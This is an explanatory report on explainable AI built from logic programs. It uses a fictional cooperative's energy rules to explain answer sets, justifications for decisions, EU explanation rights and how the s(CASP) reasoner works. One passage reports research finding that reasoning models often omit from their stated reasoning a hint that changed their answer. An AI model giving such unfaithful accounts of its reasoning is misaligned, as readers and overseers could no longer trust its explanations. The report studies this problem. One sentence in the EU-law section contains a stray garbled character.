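# Explainable AI through logic programs: justifications for automated decisions that members of an organisation can check

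## Decisions made by written rules: basic terms and an example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to the people who use them or are subject to them. Much of its recent work concerns models that learn from data. An older line of work uses if-then rules that people write in a formal notation, so that a computer can apply them to the facts of each case. A logic program is a set of such rules and facts. Because the rules and facts are written as text, the steps that lead from them to a decision can also serve as the reasons for it.

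Typically, an organisation automates a decision its staff used to make by hand, such as how a school authority allocates places or how a farming cooperative shares out electricity. A few people write the software, and most of the others affected by its results never see the code. In this report, a *member* is anyone who belongs to such an organisation or is subject to its decisions, and who may ask for reasons. Farmers in the cooperative and parents of school applicants are both members. A member who loses out will want to know which rule decided the outcome and which record it used. How easily they can find out depends a good deal on the form in which the organisation keeps its rules.

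### Facts, rules and queries

Suppose a farming cooperative sometimes has surplus energy to give away. The cooperative, its farms and its figures are fictional, but the setting follows a system for agricultural cooperatives that Fidilio-Allende and Arias describe in *Extended abstract*. The cooperative's policy has three rules. A farm gets surplus energy if it is a member, pays fairly and is not suspended. It pays fairly if its monthly wage per worker is at least 0.4 times its monthly output per worker, both in the same currency. It is suspended if its fees are unpaid.

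The simplest ingredient of a logic program is a fact:

```
member(ana).
```

The fact `member(ana).` means "Ana's farm is a member." The word before the brackets is a predicate, which names a property or relation, and the brackets contain whatever it applies to. Facts can also include numbers. For example, `wage(ana, 1800).` means that Ana's farm pays each worker 1,800 a month.

A rule states what follows from what:

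```
suspended(ana) :- unpaid_fees(ana).
```

"Ana's farm is suspended if it has unpaid fees." The sign `:-` reads as "if". The conclusion on its left is the head of the rule, the conditions on its right are the body, and a comma between two conditions reads as "and". Nobody wants to write this rule again for every farm, so the notation has variables, which begin with a capital letter:

```
suspended(F) :- unpaid_fees(F).
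```

"Any farm F is suspended if F has unpaid fees." A query puts a question to the program:

```
?- gets_energy(ana).
```

"Does Ana's farm get surplus energy?" With a variable in place of the name, `?- gets_energy(F).`, the question becomes which farms get it.

The whole policy, with the records for two farms, then looks like this (a percent sign opens a comment):

```
% Records
member(ana).   wage(ana, 1800).   output(ana, 4000).
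member(bea).   wage(bea, 1500).   output(bea, 4000).

% Rules
gets_energy(F) :- member(F), pays_fairly(F), not suspended(F).
pays_fairly(F) :- wage(F, W), output(F, O), W >= 0.4 * O.
suspended(F)   :- unpaid_fees(F).
```

Both farms have an output of 4,000 per worker, so the threshold is 0.4 × 4,000 = 1,600. Ana's farm pays 1,800, which meets the threshold. Bea's farm pays 1,500, which is 100 too little. The records contain no unpaid fees for either farm, so neither is suspended. Only Ana's farm qualifies for surplus energy.

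### What a missing record means

The condition `not suspended(F)` in the first rule holds whenever the program offers no way to derive `suspended(F)`, so it doesn't require proof that the farm is in good standing. This is called default negation, and *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) defines it in these terms. The full rule therefore means that a farm gets surplus energy if it is a member, pays fairly, and nothing in the program shows it to be suspended.

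Default negation goes together with the closed-world assumption, which Lifschitz (2008), in *What Is Answer Set Programming?*, traces to work by Ray Reiter in 1978. Under this assumption a predicate does not hold of something unless there is evidence that it does. A programmer can write the assumption down as a rule of its own:

```
-unpaid_fees(F) :- member(F), not unpaid_fees(F).
```

"A member farm has no unpaid fees if there is no evidence that it has any." The minus sign is a stronger negation than `not`. It means that a statement is known to be false, whereas `not` means only that it can't be shown to be true. Lifschitz illustrates the difference with an example by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, about a bus at a railway crossing. Under the rule `cross :- not train.` the bus may cross when there is no information about an approaching train, even if that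 is because the driver has not looked. Under `cross :- -train.` it may cross only when the driver knows that no train is coming.

For the fees, the laxer reading is probably sensible, because a treasurer keeps a list of who owes money, not of who doesn't. A program can make the closed-world assumption for some predicates and leave others open, so each use of `not` is a small policy decision by whoever wrote the rules. Under this assumption, a missing fact can help or hurt a farm, and the program gives no warning that it is missing. If the treasurer forgets to enter Ana's arrears, her farm gets energy it should not have had. If a clerk forgets to enter the wage she pays, the program cannot derive `pays_fairly(ana)`, and her farm gets no energy, however well she pays.

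A new record can also undo a conclusion. If the fact `unpaid_fees(ana).` is added, Ana's farm becomes suspended and loses its energy, although all the records that supported the earlier conclusion are still there. This property, called nonmonotonicity, is absent from classical logic, where extra premises never remove a consequence. Eiter and colleagues list it among the notable features of such programs, and it makes them convenient for rules with exceptions. However, a decision holds only relative to the records as they stood when the program ran. A member who checks it a month later against the current records may be using different facts from those the program used.

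### Answer sets

An answer set is a set of statements that the program accepts together. The cooperative's program has exactly one. Apart from the recorded facts, which always belong to it, the set is:

```
{ pays_fairly(ana), gets_energy(ana) }
```

"Ana's farm pays fairly and gets surplus energy." Any statement outside the set counts as false, and `gets_energy(bea)` is outside it.

*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) introduced the exact definition of answer sets, under the name of stable models. The definition tests a guessed set of statements, M. The test first writes the rules out for each individual, so that the rule about F becomes one rule about Ana and another about Bea. It then deletes every rule that has a condition `not x` where x is in M, because M contradicts that condition. From the rules that remain, it deletes the `not` conditions,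 because M satisfies them. The resulting program has no negation, so it has one smallest set of consequences. M is an answer set only if it is exactly that set.

For the cooperative, let M be the recorded facts plus `pays_fairly(ana)` and `gets_energy(ana)`. Neither farm is suspended according to M, so we remove no rules and only delete the condition `not suspended(F)`. The rules then yield `pays_fairly(ana)` from Ana's wage and output, and `gets_energy(ana)` from that. They yield nothing new about Bea. The recorded facts and these two conclusions together are exactly M, so the guess passes.

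Now take a program of two lines:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

The program "p holds if there is no way to derive q, and q holds if there is no way to derive p" has two answer sets, {p} and {q}, and gives no reason to prefer either. If we guess {p}, we delete the second rule because it requires the absence of p, and the first rule loses its condition and becomes the fact p. The consequences are {p}, which matches the guess. {q} passes in the same way. The empty set fails because both rules become facts and yield {p, q}. The guess {p, q} fails because both rules are deleted and nothing can be derived. A program can also have no answer sets. With the single rule `p :- not p.`, guessing {p} deletes the only rule that could derive p, and guessing the empty set turns that rule into the fact p, so neither guess matches its consequences.

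Eiter and colleagues illustrate the two-line pattern with an example that alludes to the Grimms' tale of the Bremen town musicians. The manager of the troupe sells any old donkey that does not play in it, and every donkey he keeps plays. For a donkey aged 25, there is one answer set in which it is sold and another in which it plays. Telling someone only that the rules support the sale is true but rather misleading, because the rules support the opposite equally well. To settle the matter, the manager has to add something, such as the rule `:- musician(d).`, which has an empty head and eliminates every answer set in which donkey d is a musician.

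Gelfond and Lifschitz show that a program has a single answer set when, roughly, no chain of rules leads from a statement back to itself through a `not`. In the cooperative's rules, getting energy depends on not being suspended, and suspension depends on unpaid fees. The chain stops there, so these rules and records allow only one outcome each for Ana and Bea.

### From expert systems to answer set programming

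Somebody wrote the figure 0.4 into the program, and anyone with access to the program can find the line. A model learned from data is made differently. *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) gives the example of a consumer lender that collects the income, age, years in job and repayment history of past customers, together with the outcome of each application, and uses an algorithm to fit a model that can then judge new applicants. Such a model may be very accurate, but its inner workings do not make clear how the result depends on the input, and it may have no line that corresponds to the 0.4.

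This gives written rules an advantage, and Eiter and colleagues think that people understand them more easily than neural networks. But Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, warn that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they work with symbols. Three rules about energy are easy to follow, but a large program is harder, especially since its text does not specify an order of steps. A user may not be able to see why it produced a particular result.

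People have been trying to draw explanations, or accounts of how or why a system gave its output, from written rules for about half a century. They began with expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. A typical MYCIN rule concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if its gram stain is negative and it is a coccus. The cooperative's rules have no such grades, so a farm either pays fairly or doesn't. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that grew out of a 1977 paper, describes how a doctor could question the program. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY and read, in English, the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again brought up the next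 goal and the rule linked to it. The command HOW traced the evidence, and for the gram stain it ended with the reply "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered earlier.

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes these systems as inherently explainable because a person could trace a conclusion back through the rules to the factors behind it. However, Čyras and colleagues recount that the first generation of expert systems could show which rules had led to a decision but little about the system's overall goals or strategy, which a second generation then tried to supply. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes a deeper gap. A rule that links findings to a disease condenses a whole model of that disease, but it leaves out the model, which is the only thing that can support the rule. The cooperative has the same problem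 on a small scale, since its program contains the number 0.4 but doesn't record why the members chose 0.4 rather than 0.5.

Logic programming got its own language in 1972, when Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built Prolog in Marseille. They drew on Robert Kowalski's insight that one can read a rule both as a statement and as a procedure for solving a problem. According to *Euclid-MCP* (2026), Prolog became a natural foundation for many expert systems and lost mainstream attention along with them when statistical machine learning took over, but both remain relevant where an organisation needs deterministic reasoning it can audit.

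Prolog had a `not` from early on, but researchers disputed its exact meaning for years. Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed stable models as one answer in 1988, but they regarded programs with several stable models, or with none, as cases to which their definition did not apply. About a decade later, other researchers found a use for such programs. They wrote a search problem as a program whose answer sets are the problem's solutions, so it can have several answer sets, or none if the problem has no solution. Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński date the first formulation of this approach, answer set programming (ASP), to two papers of 1999. Earlier work on planning and product configuration had anticipated it, and by 2008 Lifschitz could also cite its use in decision support for the Space Shuttle and in reconstructing the family trees of languages.

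Programs that find answer sets typically output the sets without giving reasons for them. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020), Arias, Carro and colleagues proposed getting these reasons from the reasoner s(CASP). It starts from a query such as `?- gets_energy(ana).` and works back through the rules that could establish it.

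## Why a decision should come with a justification before it is trusted

The cooperative's software refuses Bea's farm any surplus energy. The cooperative could tell her only that the software's decisions have always matched the treasurer's in tests, or it could tell her that the policy requires a wage of at least 1,600 and its records show she pays 1,500. Both replies give her some reason to believe the result, but only the second lets her check her payroll to see whether the record is right. People disagree about how much this matters. Some philosophers think good test results are enough to trust a decision, and there is evidence that giving people reasons can make them believe wrong answers.

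### Trust, reliance and two kinds of reason

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. A farmer can rely on a milking machine just because it has a good record. On many philosophical accounts, trust involves more, such as expecting good will from the other party, so it makes sense to trust a treasurer but only to rely on a machine. On other accounts, without this condition, a system is trustworthy if it reliably does its job. Bea relies on the program to compute the threshold, and she trusts the people who wrote the rules and keep the records.

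Herrmann (2026) warns in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that workers who trust AI too little become inefficient, while those who trust it too much can cause serious harm. Cheon (2025) writes in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that the recipients of a decision need warranted trust, which is trust they have good grounds for.

Grounds of this kind can come from two sorts of reason, which *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is whatever moved someone to act, good or bad, while a normative reason is one that makes the action right. Suppose the treasurer refuses Bea because he dislikes her brother, and her wage also happens to be too low. His dislike is the motivating reason, and her low wage is the normative reason, at least if the policy is a good one. An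 account of how the refusal came about would have to mention the brother, but an account of why it was correct would not.

A justification derives a decision from stated rules and facts, so a reader can check each step. It can show Bea that her refusal follows from the policy and the records, but not that 0.4 was the right figure to choose. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for the norms and values that guide a system's use. The members' reasons for choosing 0.4, which the program leaves out, would be a justification in that sense.

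### Four arguments for giving reasons

The simplest argument is that any system that decides many cases will get some of them wrong. The person concerned often knows things about her own case that nobody else in the organisation knows, but she can use that knowledge only if the organisation tells her which records the decision rests on. If a clerk typed 1,500 where Bea's payroll has 1,800, she will notice at once, whereas an auditor who samples fifty farms may never open her file. Errors like this call for a justification of every decision, but a mistake in a rule may not. If a programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`, every farm exactly at the threshold loses its energy, and a periodic audit or a few test cases should find that without anyone complaining.

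Another argument starts from the right to challenge a decision:

1. A member may challenge a decision that goes against her.
2. A challenge has to dispute something in particular: a record, the way a rule applies to her, or the rule itself.
3. Without reasons she can't tell which of these to dispute.

A right to challenge a decision is therefore worth little without reasons. The European consumer organisation BEUC makes a similar argument in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) and adds that people also need reasons to detect discrimination. Kolářová and Schmude point out that reasons help people decide where to take a challenge, such as whether to go to court. Bea would take a wrong wage to the clerk, but an unfair threshold to the members' meeting. An audit cannot replace this, because the challenge is hers and concerns her own case. However, the cooperative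 might reasonably give reasons only to those who ask, since a farm that gets its energy will seldom want them.

The argument from autonomy is harder to state precisely. People run their own lives partly by anticipating how others will treat them and judging whether that treatment is acceptable. If Bea is refused without reasons, she can do neither, so an organisation that respects her will give her reasons. The published policy may well be enough for planning, since she can read the figure 0.4 and raise her wages. To judge how the cooperative has treated her, she needs the reasons in her own case. Kolářová and Schmude connect this with informed deference, in which citizens accept an institution's authority only after scrutinising it. Cheon instead considers the autonomy of the people who use an algorithm to make decisions about others. On that view, the reasons would also protect the treasurer's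 autonomy, because without them he can only pass on what the software produced.

Members may also want reasons so that they can hold the cooperative to its announced policy. To do this they must compare its decisions with the policy, which requires a record of the grounds for each decision. But one justification cannot show equal treatment. Bea's ratio of wage to output is 0.375. The cooperative could refuse her by citing a threshold of 0.4, and give energy to a neighbour with a ratio of 0.36 by citing a threshold of 0.35. Each justification looks reasonable on its own, and a member would have to read both to see that the thresholds differ.

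This is therefore mainly a job for periodic audits, although an auditor needs the justifications, or the rules and records to reproduce them. Kolářová and Schmude think that institutions, not the individuals they govern, should be responsible for checking whether automated decisions are legitimate. They cite cookie banners as a warning. The law made each user responsible for her own consent without giving her a simple way to exercise control, and many people stopped paying attention.

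### Tested accuracy instead of reasons

The best argument against requiring a justification is that people constantly trust things they don't understand, and are often right to. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Trust in the drug rests on a system of clinical trials and regulators, and would disappear if the public came to believe that the regulator didn't care about safety. Similarly, if an algorithm has performed well in careful tests and a credible institution vouches for it, a justification seems to add little.

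Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding isn't enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chance by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. The example shows that a transparent system can still be a bad one, but it seems to me a poor argument for doing without transparency, because patients who couldn't see the rule would go on trusting an algorithm that didn't deserve it.

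Requiring reasons can do harm. The most accurate diagnostic model may be one that nobody can explain, and patients would be worse off if hospitals had to use a less accurate one. Cheon considers making algorithms explicable a prima facie duty, which holds unless a good enough reason overrides it. Accuracy can override it in medical diagnosis, and speed can in an emergency. Privacy may too, when a full explanation of a hiring decision would expose sensitive facts about an applicant. Cheon adds that any such trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it.

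I think the argument from accuracy depends on having an independent way to tell whether an output was right. With paracetamol, we can see whether the pain goes away. A prediction that a patient will die within a year can also be checked eventually. But there seems to be no standard for the correct allocation of surplus energy apart from what the policy and the records imply. Kolářová and Schmude similarly argue that performance statistics suit fields with an objective ground truth, such as medical imaging, but fall short where a system applies disputable human values to people's rights or their access to public goods. Babic and colleagues accept something close to this for organs. They write that whether a pattern of allocation is satisfactory is a moral question, which has to be answered with moral reasons.

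Even where accuracy can be measured, it describes a group of cases. A system that is right 99% of the time makes about 50 mistakes in 5,000 decisions, and a member cannot tell from the percentage whether the decision about her is one of them.

### When reasons raise trust in wrong answers

A more difficult objection is that explanations may do harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Some of the model's responses were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each response included an explanation and whether it gave sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong responses. People relied less on wrong responses when these gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

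This suggests that giving people reasons does not automatically make them more careful. A well-written but mistaken letter might persuade Bea to drop a complaint she ought to make. The same worry applies to a benefit that Kolářová and Schmude claim for their justifications, namely that people accept unfavourable decisions more easily when they agree with the institution's aims. They cite a project in which a local community helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants chose how to weigh values such as food access, income and travel time, and afterwards they were more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. Such willingness is welcome if the decision was right, but it does not show that the decision was right.

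*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, offers a partial reply. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. How often they followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they stood to gain. The paper concludes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough.

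A maze and a chatbot quiz are both very different from a refusal letter, but the two results fit together. An explanation that merely sounds plausible encourages people to stop thinking, while one that points to something they can easily look up gives them a chance to catch a mistake. Bea can check "Your recorded wage is 1,500" against the payroll in her drawer. She might not be able to check a proof of forty steps as easily, even if every step were correct, and the benefit depends on members being able to follow the explanation.

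### Explanations that come after the fact

The reasons given for a learned model's decision are often not the ones that produced it, though I have so far assumed that Bea's are. Babic and colleagues discuss LIME, a widely used method for explaining the output of a model whose workings are too complex to follow. Suppose a lender's model has refused Steve a loan. LIME fits a much simpler, linear model that gives the same result for Steve, and presents its coefficients, such as the weights on his income and debts, as the explanation.

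But a straight line can follow a curve closely only near one point. Suppose the lender's score is the square of an applicant's income, measured in units of ten thousand. The best-fitting line has a slope of 4 near an income of 2 and a slope of 10 near an income of 5. Steve, who earns 2, would learn that an extra unit of income adds about 4 points, while Stacey, who earns 5, would learn that it adds about 10. At best, each would learn what a small change in their own circumstances would do, but not that the model squares the income.

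SHAP, another popular method, uses a formula from game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. Babic and colleagues give the example of a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice orders first, her ride costs 10 and Bob's joining adds 10. If Bob orders first, his ride costs 15 and Alice's joining adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 for Alice and (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50 for Bob. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the passengers and divides its output among them. The shares add up correctly, but they don't describe how the model arrived at the total, just as 7.50 and 12.50 don't describe how the taxi firm sets its fares. Babic and colleagues conclude that both methods rationalise a result after the fact. Kolářová and Schmude add that such explanations select parts of a model's logic, which allows cherry-picking, and that with complex models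 nobody can check them against the real process.

Language models can state their reasons in fluent prose, which makes the problem less visible. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may have different rates, but a reader who sees only the written reasoning cannot tell whether it leaves out something that changed the answer.

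Some philosophers respond that we should care less about how an output arose. They point out that learned models tend to rely on proxies. A health system might use a patient's expected medical costs as a proxy for medical need, and full disclosure of the calculation would not tell the patient whether cost is a fair measure of need. A sound argument that the decision is right would help, even if a second program wrote it afterwards and it bore no relation to the first program's computation. People could judge this argument as they judge a loan officer's, by asking whether the stated grounds are good and consistently applied, without needing to know what the officer was thinking.

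Babic and colleagues similarly argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. They compare this to a US appeal court, where the judge looks for errors in the trial judge's stated reasons and does not try to discover that judge's true motives. They leave open whether a machine should ever produce the justifications.

I find this persuasive about what people ultimately want, but much less persuasive about what would happen in practice. A program for composing arguments would hide a case like the two farms with different thresholds, because each letter is reasonable on its own. Defenders answer that auditors should compare the stated reasons across cases. That might work, but Bea sees only one letter, so she depends on the auditors doing their job. Defenders also say that a wrong decision is hard to defend without some error in fact or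 logic, which a competent reader can catch. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives this a little support, since contradictions made people more cautious. But overall, the same people relied more on wrong answers when an explanation came with them.

Much of this dispute disappears when the program consists of the organisation's own rules. Kolářová and Schmude distinguish systems that automate rules an institution already had, as some software for welfare eligibility does, from systems that learn from past decisions or from a chosen target. The cooperative's program automates existing rules. The steps by which it fails to derive `gets_energy(bea)` also show that the refusal is correct under the policy, so Bea can get an account that is both honest and useful.

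She may still want to know the reasons for the policy. Kolářová and Schmude propose that an answer should state the values involved, include several points of view, invite objections and suit the person it addresses. Their examples concern a system for rating jobseekers' employability, which Austria's employment agency planned to use until the project was halted in 2020. One example sets out the arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles behind the system. Their position paper proposes these designs but does not test them. The cooperative could write a similar explanation, including the objections, from the minutes of the meeting where 0.4 was chosen.

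### What EU law requires at the end of 2026

In the European Union some of these arguments have legal force, mostly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to personal data whether a program uses hand-written rules or a learned model. Ana's wage record is personal data if she runs the farm in her own name, but generally not if the farm is a company.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Loredan explains in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that "solely" suggests no human was meaningfully involved. A decision would probably still count as solely automated if a treasurer approved every result without looking at it. Exceptions apply where a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation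 that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 does not mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) comes closer, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, which people often cite as though it were an article. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights on their own. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In Loredan's view, a 2025 judgment on credit scoring by the EU's Court of Justice arguably confirmed that it does.

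The EU's AI Act has a more explicit provision. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system to reach a decision about her. They must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. There are several conditions:

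- The decision was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- It has legal or similarly significant effects on her.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other EU law does not already give her the same right.

Annex III covers systems that decide on admission to schools, but decisions about a farming cooperative's surplus energy don't obviously fall under any of its headings. It is also uncertain whether a hand-written logic program is an AI system under the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems that merely execute rules defined by people but includes logic-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge, and a reasoner such as s(CASP) is a borderline case.

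It is also unclear when the right takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Less than a month before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It左 the wording of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its original date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. If a parent requested an explanation in December 2026, the school authority could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and the right therefore does not apply, while the parent could argue that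 it does.

The GDPR may also change, as the European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected that a company could then call automation necessary simply because it had designed its service that way (interview with Vorniceanu, 2026, in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped the change.

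The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position would let an organisation treat requests for personal data as excessive if the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once the Parliament has its own position. Until the two agree, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

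## How a goal-directed program finds an answer

A clerk deciding whether Ana's farm gets surplus energy would start from the rule about getting energy. He would check whether she is a member, how her wage compares with her output and whether she owes fees. He would not need to open Bea's file. The reasoner s(CASP) works in much the same way. Most other answer set programming systems first work out what the rules imply for every farm, which affects how fast they answer and how easy the answer is to explain.

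### Grounding and search

In these other systems, a grounder first replaces the variables in each rule with all the values they could take. A solver then uses the resulting rules to search for complete answer sets.

The cooperative's rule about fair pay has three variables, F, W and O. The program's six constants are the two farms and the numbers 1,800, 1,500, 4,000 and 0.4. Replacing each variable with every constant in turn gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions of the rule, most of them absurd, such as those with 1,800 in place of a farm. Practical grounders skip most of the useless versions, but grounding can still produce programs of prohibitive size, according to *Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021).

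Numbers make this harder because a grounder needs a finite list of the values each variable can take, and there are infinitely many amounts between 0 and 1. The widely used solver clingo doesn't support decimals, so the cooperative would have to rewrite its threshold as 10 × W ≥ 4 × O. Grounding also removes the variables and the relations between them, which *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* describes as an obstacle to explaining the answers.

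### Why Ana's farm gets energy

In *Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding*, Marple, Salazar and Gupta (2017) presented s(ASP), a reasoner that starts from a query and never grounds the program. They write that until shortly before then, researchers had thought such a procedure impossible even for programs without variables. In *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2018) rebuilt s(ASP) as s(CASP), which is several times faster and adds numerical constraints.

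Before anyone enters a query, the s(CASP) compiler prepares the program. It generates dual rules, which state when each predicate fails, and it collects the global constraints, which every answer has to satisfy. Arias, Carro and Gupta (2021), in *Towards Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, set out what happens next. In outline, s(CASP) does the following:

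1. It takes the first condition of the query and finds a fact or rule whose head matches it. The match gives values to variables.
2. If it has found a rule, it proves the conditions in the body in the same way, from left to right.
3. It passes numerical comparisons to a constraint solver, which checks that they can all hold together.
4. For a condition with `not`, it uses the dual rules.
5. If it cannot prove a condition, it backtracks, which means that it returns to the last point where it had another option and tries that instead.
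6. When the whole query has succeeded, it checks the global constraints.

The query `?- gets_energy(ana).` matches the head `gets_energy(F)` with F = ana, leaving three conditions to prove: `member(ana)`, `pays_fairly(ana)` and `not suspended(ana)`. The first matches a fact. For the second, s(CASP) uses the fair-pay rule, finds W = 1800 and O = 4000 in the records, and passes the comparison 1800 ≥ 0.4 × 4000 to the constraint solver, which confirms that it holds. For the third, s(CASP) uses the dual rule, under which a farm is not suspended if it has no unpaid fees. The program has no fact or rule that could show anyone has unpaid fees, so this condition holds too. The cooperative's program has no global constraints, so the query succeeds.

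The constraint solver is more useful when a variable has no value yet. Suppose the cooperative moved its comparison into a separate rule (s(CASP) programs mark numerical constraints with the sign `#`):

```
fair_wage(W, O) :- W #>= 0.4 * O.
```

Under the rule "W is a fair wage for output O if it is at least 0.4 times O", the query `?- fair_wage(W, 4000).` returns the constraint W ≥ 1600, and `?- not fair_wage(W, 4000).` returns W < 1600. A farmer could learn the threshold for her own output without trying one wage after another. The solver calculates with exact fractions, so a farm exactly at the threshold doesn't lose its energy because of a rounding error.

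### Rules for when a statement fails

Prolog handles `not member(F)` by trying to prove `member(F)`. It finds Ana, so it concludes that the negated condition fails, as though there were nobody outside the cooperative. s(CASP) instead answers that F can be anything other than Ana or Bea. To do this, it needs rules for when something is not a member, which nobody has written.

The compiler derives them from the rules that people did write. It starts from Clark's completion, which Keith Clark published in 1978. This treats the rules for a predicate as a full list of the ways in which it can hold, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". For a predicate p with k rules, the completion is:

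```
p(x)   ↔  p₁(x) ∨ ... ∨ pₖ(x)
pᵢ(x)  ↔  ∃y ( b₁ ∧ ... ∧ bₘ ∧ ¬bₘ₊₁ ∧ ... ∧ ¬bₙ )
```

"p holds of x exactly when at least one of its k rules applies. Rule i applies exactly when some values y meet all its conditions." Here x stands for the variables in a rule's head and y for those that occur only in its body. The signs ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not".

The compiler then negates both sides and applies De Morgan's laws. According to these, "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B". In a similar way, "there are no values that meet all the conditions" becomes "all values miss at least one condition":

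```
¬p(x)   ↔  ¬p₁(x) ∧ ... ∧ ¬pₖ(x)
¬pᵢ(x)  ↔  ∀y ( ¬b₁ ∨ ... ∨ ¬bₘ ∨ bₘ₊₁ ∨ ... ∨ bₙ )
```

p fails for x exactly when all its rules fail. Rule i fails exactly when, for every value of y, at least one of its conditions is not met.

Applied to the cooperative's program, and without the helper predicates that the compiler adds for each original rule, this gives:

```
not gets_energy(F) :- not member(F).
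not gets_energy(F) :- member(F), not pays_fairly(F).
not gets_energy(F) :- member(F), pays_fairly(F), suspended(F).

not member(F)      :- F \= ana, F \= bea.
not suspended(F)   :- not unpaid_fees(F).
not unpaid_fees(F).
```

"A farm gets no energy if it isn't a member, or if it is a member but doesn't pay fairly, or if it is a member that pays fairly but is suspended. Anything other than Ana's and Bea's farms is not a member. A farm is not suspended if it has no unpaid fees, and no farm has unpaid fees." An auditor can make s(CASP) print these generated rules next to the original ones. Some methods for deleting confidential predicates from a program also use these rules.

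The rule about unfair pay does not strictly need the condition `member(F)`. The compiler repeats earlier conditions so that s(CASP) doesn't find the same answer several times, but the repetition can hide a reason for refusal from members. If Bea underpaid and also owed fees, only the rule about pay would apply to her, and the proof would not mention the fees. She could raise the wages she pays and then be refused again. s(CASP) has an option that leaves out the repeated conditions. *A Short Tutorial on s(CASP)* (Arias, Gupta and Carro, 2021) suggests it for programs without variables, where the usual dual rules can lose relevant answers.

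The dual of the rule about fair pay is more complicated, because W and O occur only in its body:

```
not pays_fairly(F) :- forall(W, forall(O, not fair(F, W, O))).

not fair(F, W, O) :- not wage(F, W).
not fair(F, W, O) :- wage(F, W), not output(F, O).
not fair(F, W, O) :- wage(F, W), output(F, O), W #< 0.4 * O.
```

"A farm does not pay fairly if, for every pair of amounts W and O, either W is not its recorded wage, or O is not its recorded output, or W is less than 0.4 times O." Here `forall` is a universal quantifier, and `fair` is a helper predicate for the body of the original rule. One pair of amounts that fails a condition of the original rule doesn't prove that the pay is unfair. For example, a pair with W = 7 fails because 7 is not Ana's wage, even if her pay is fair.

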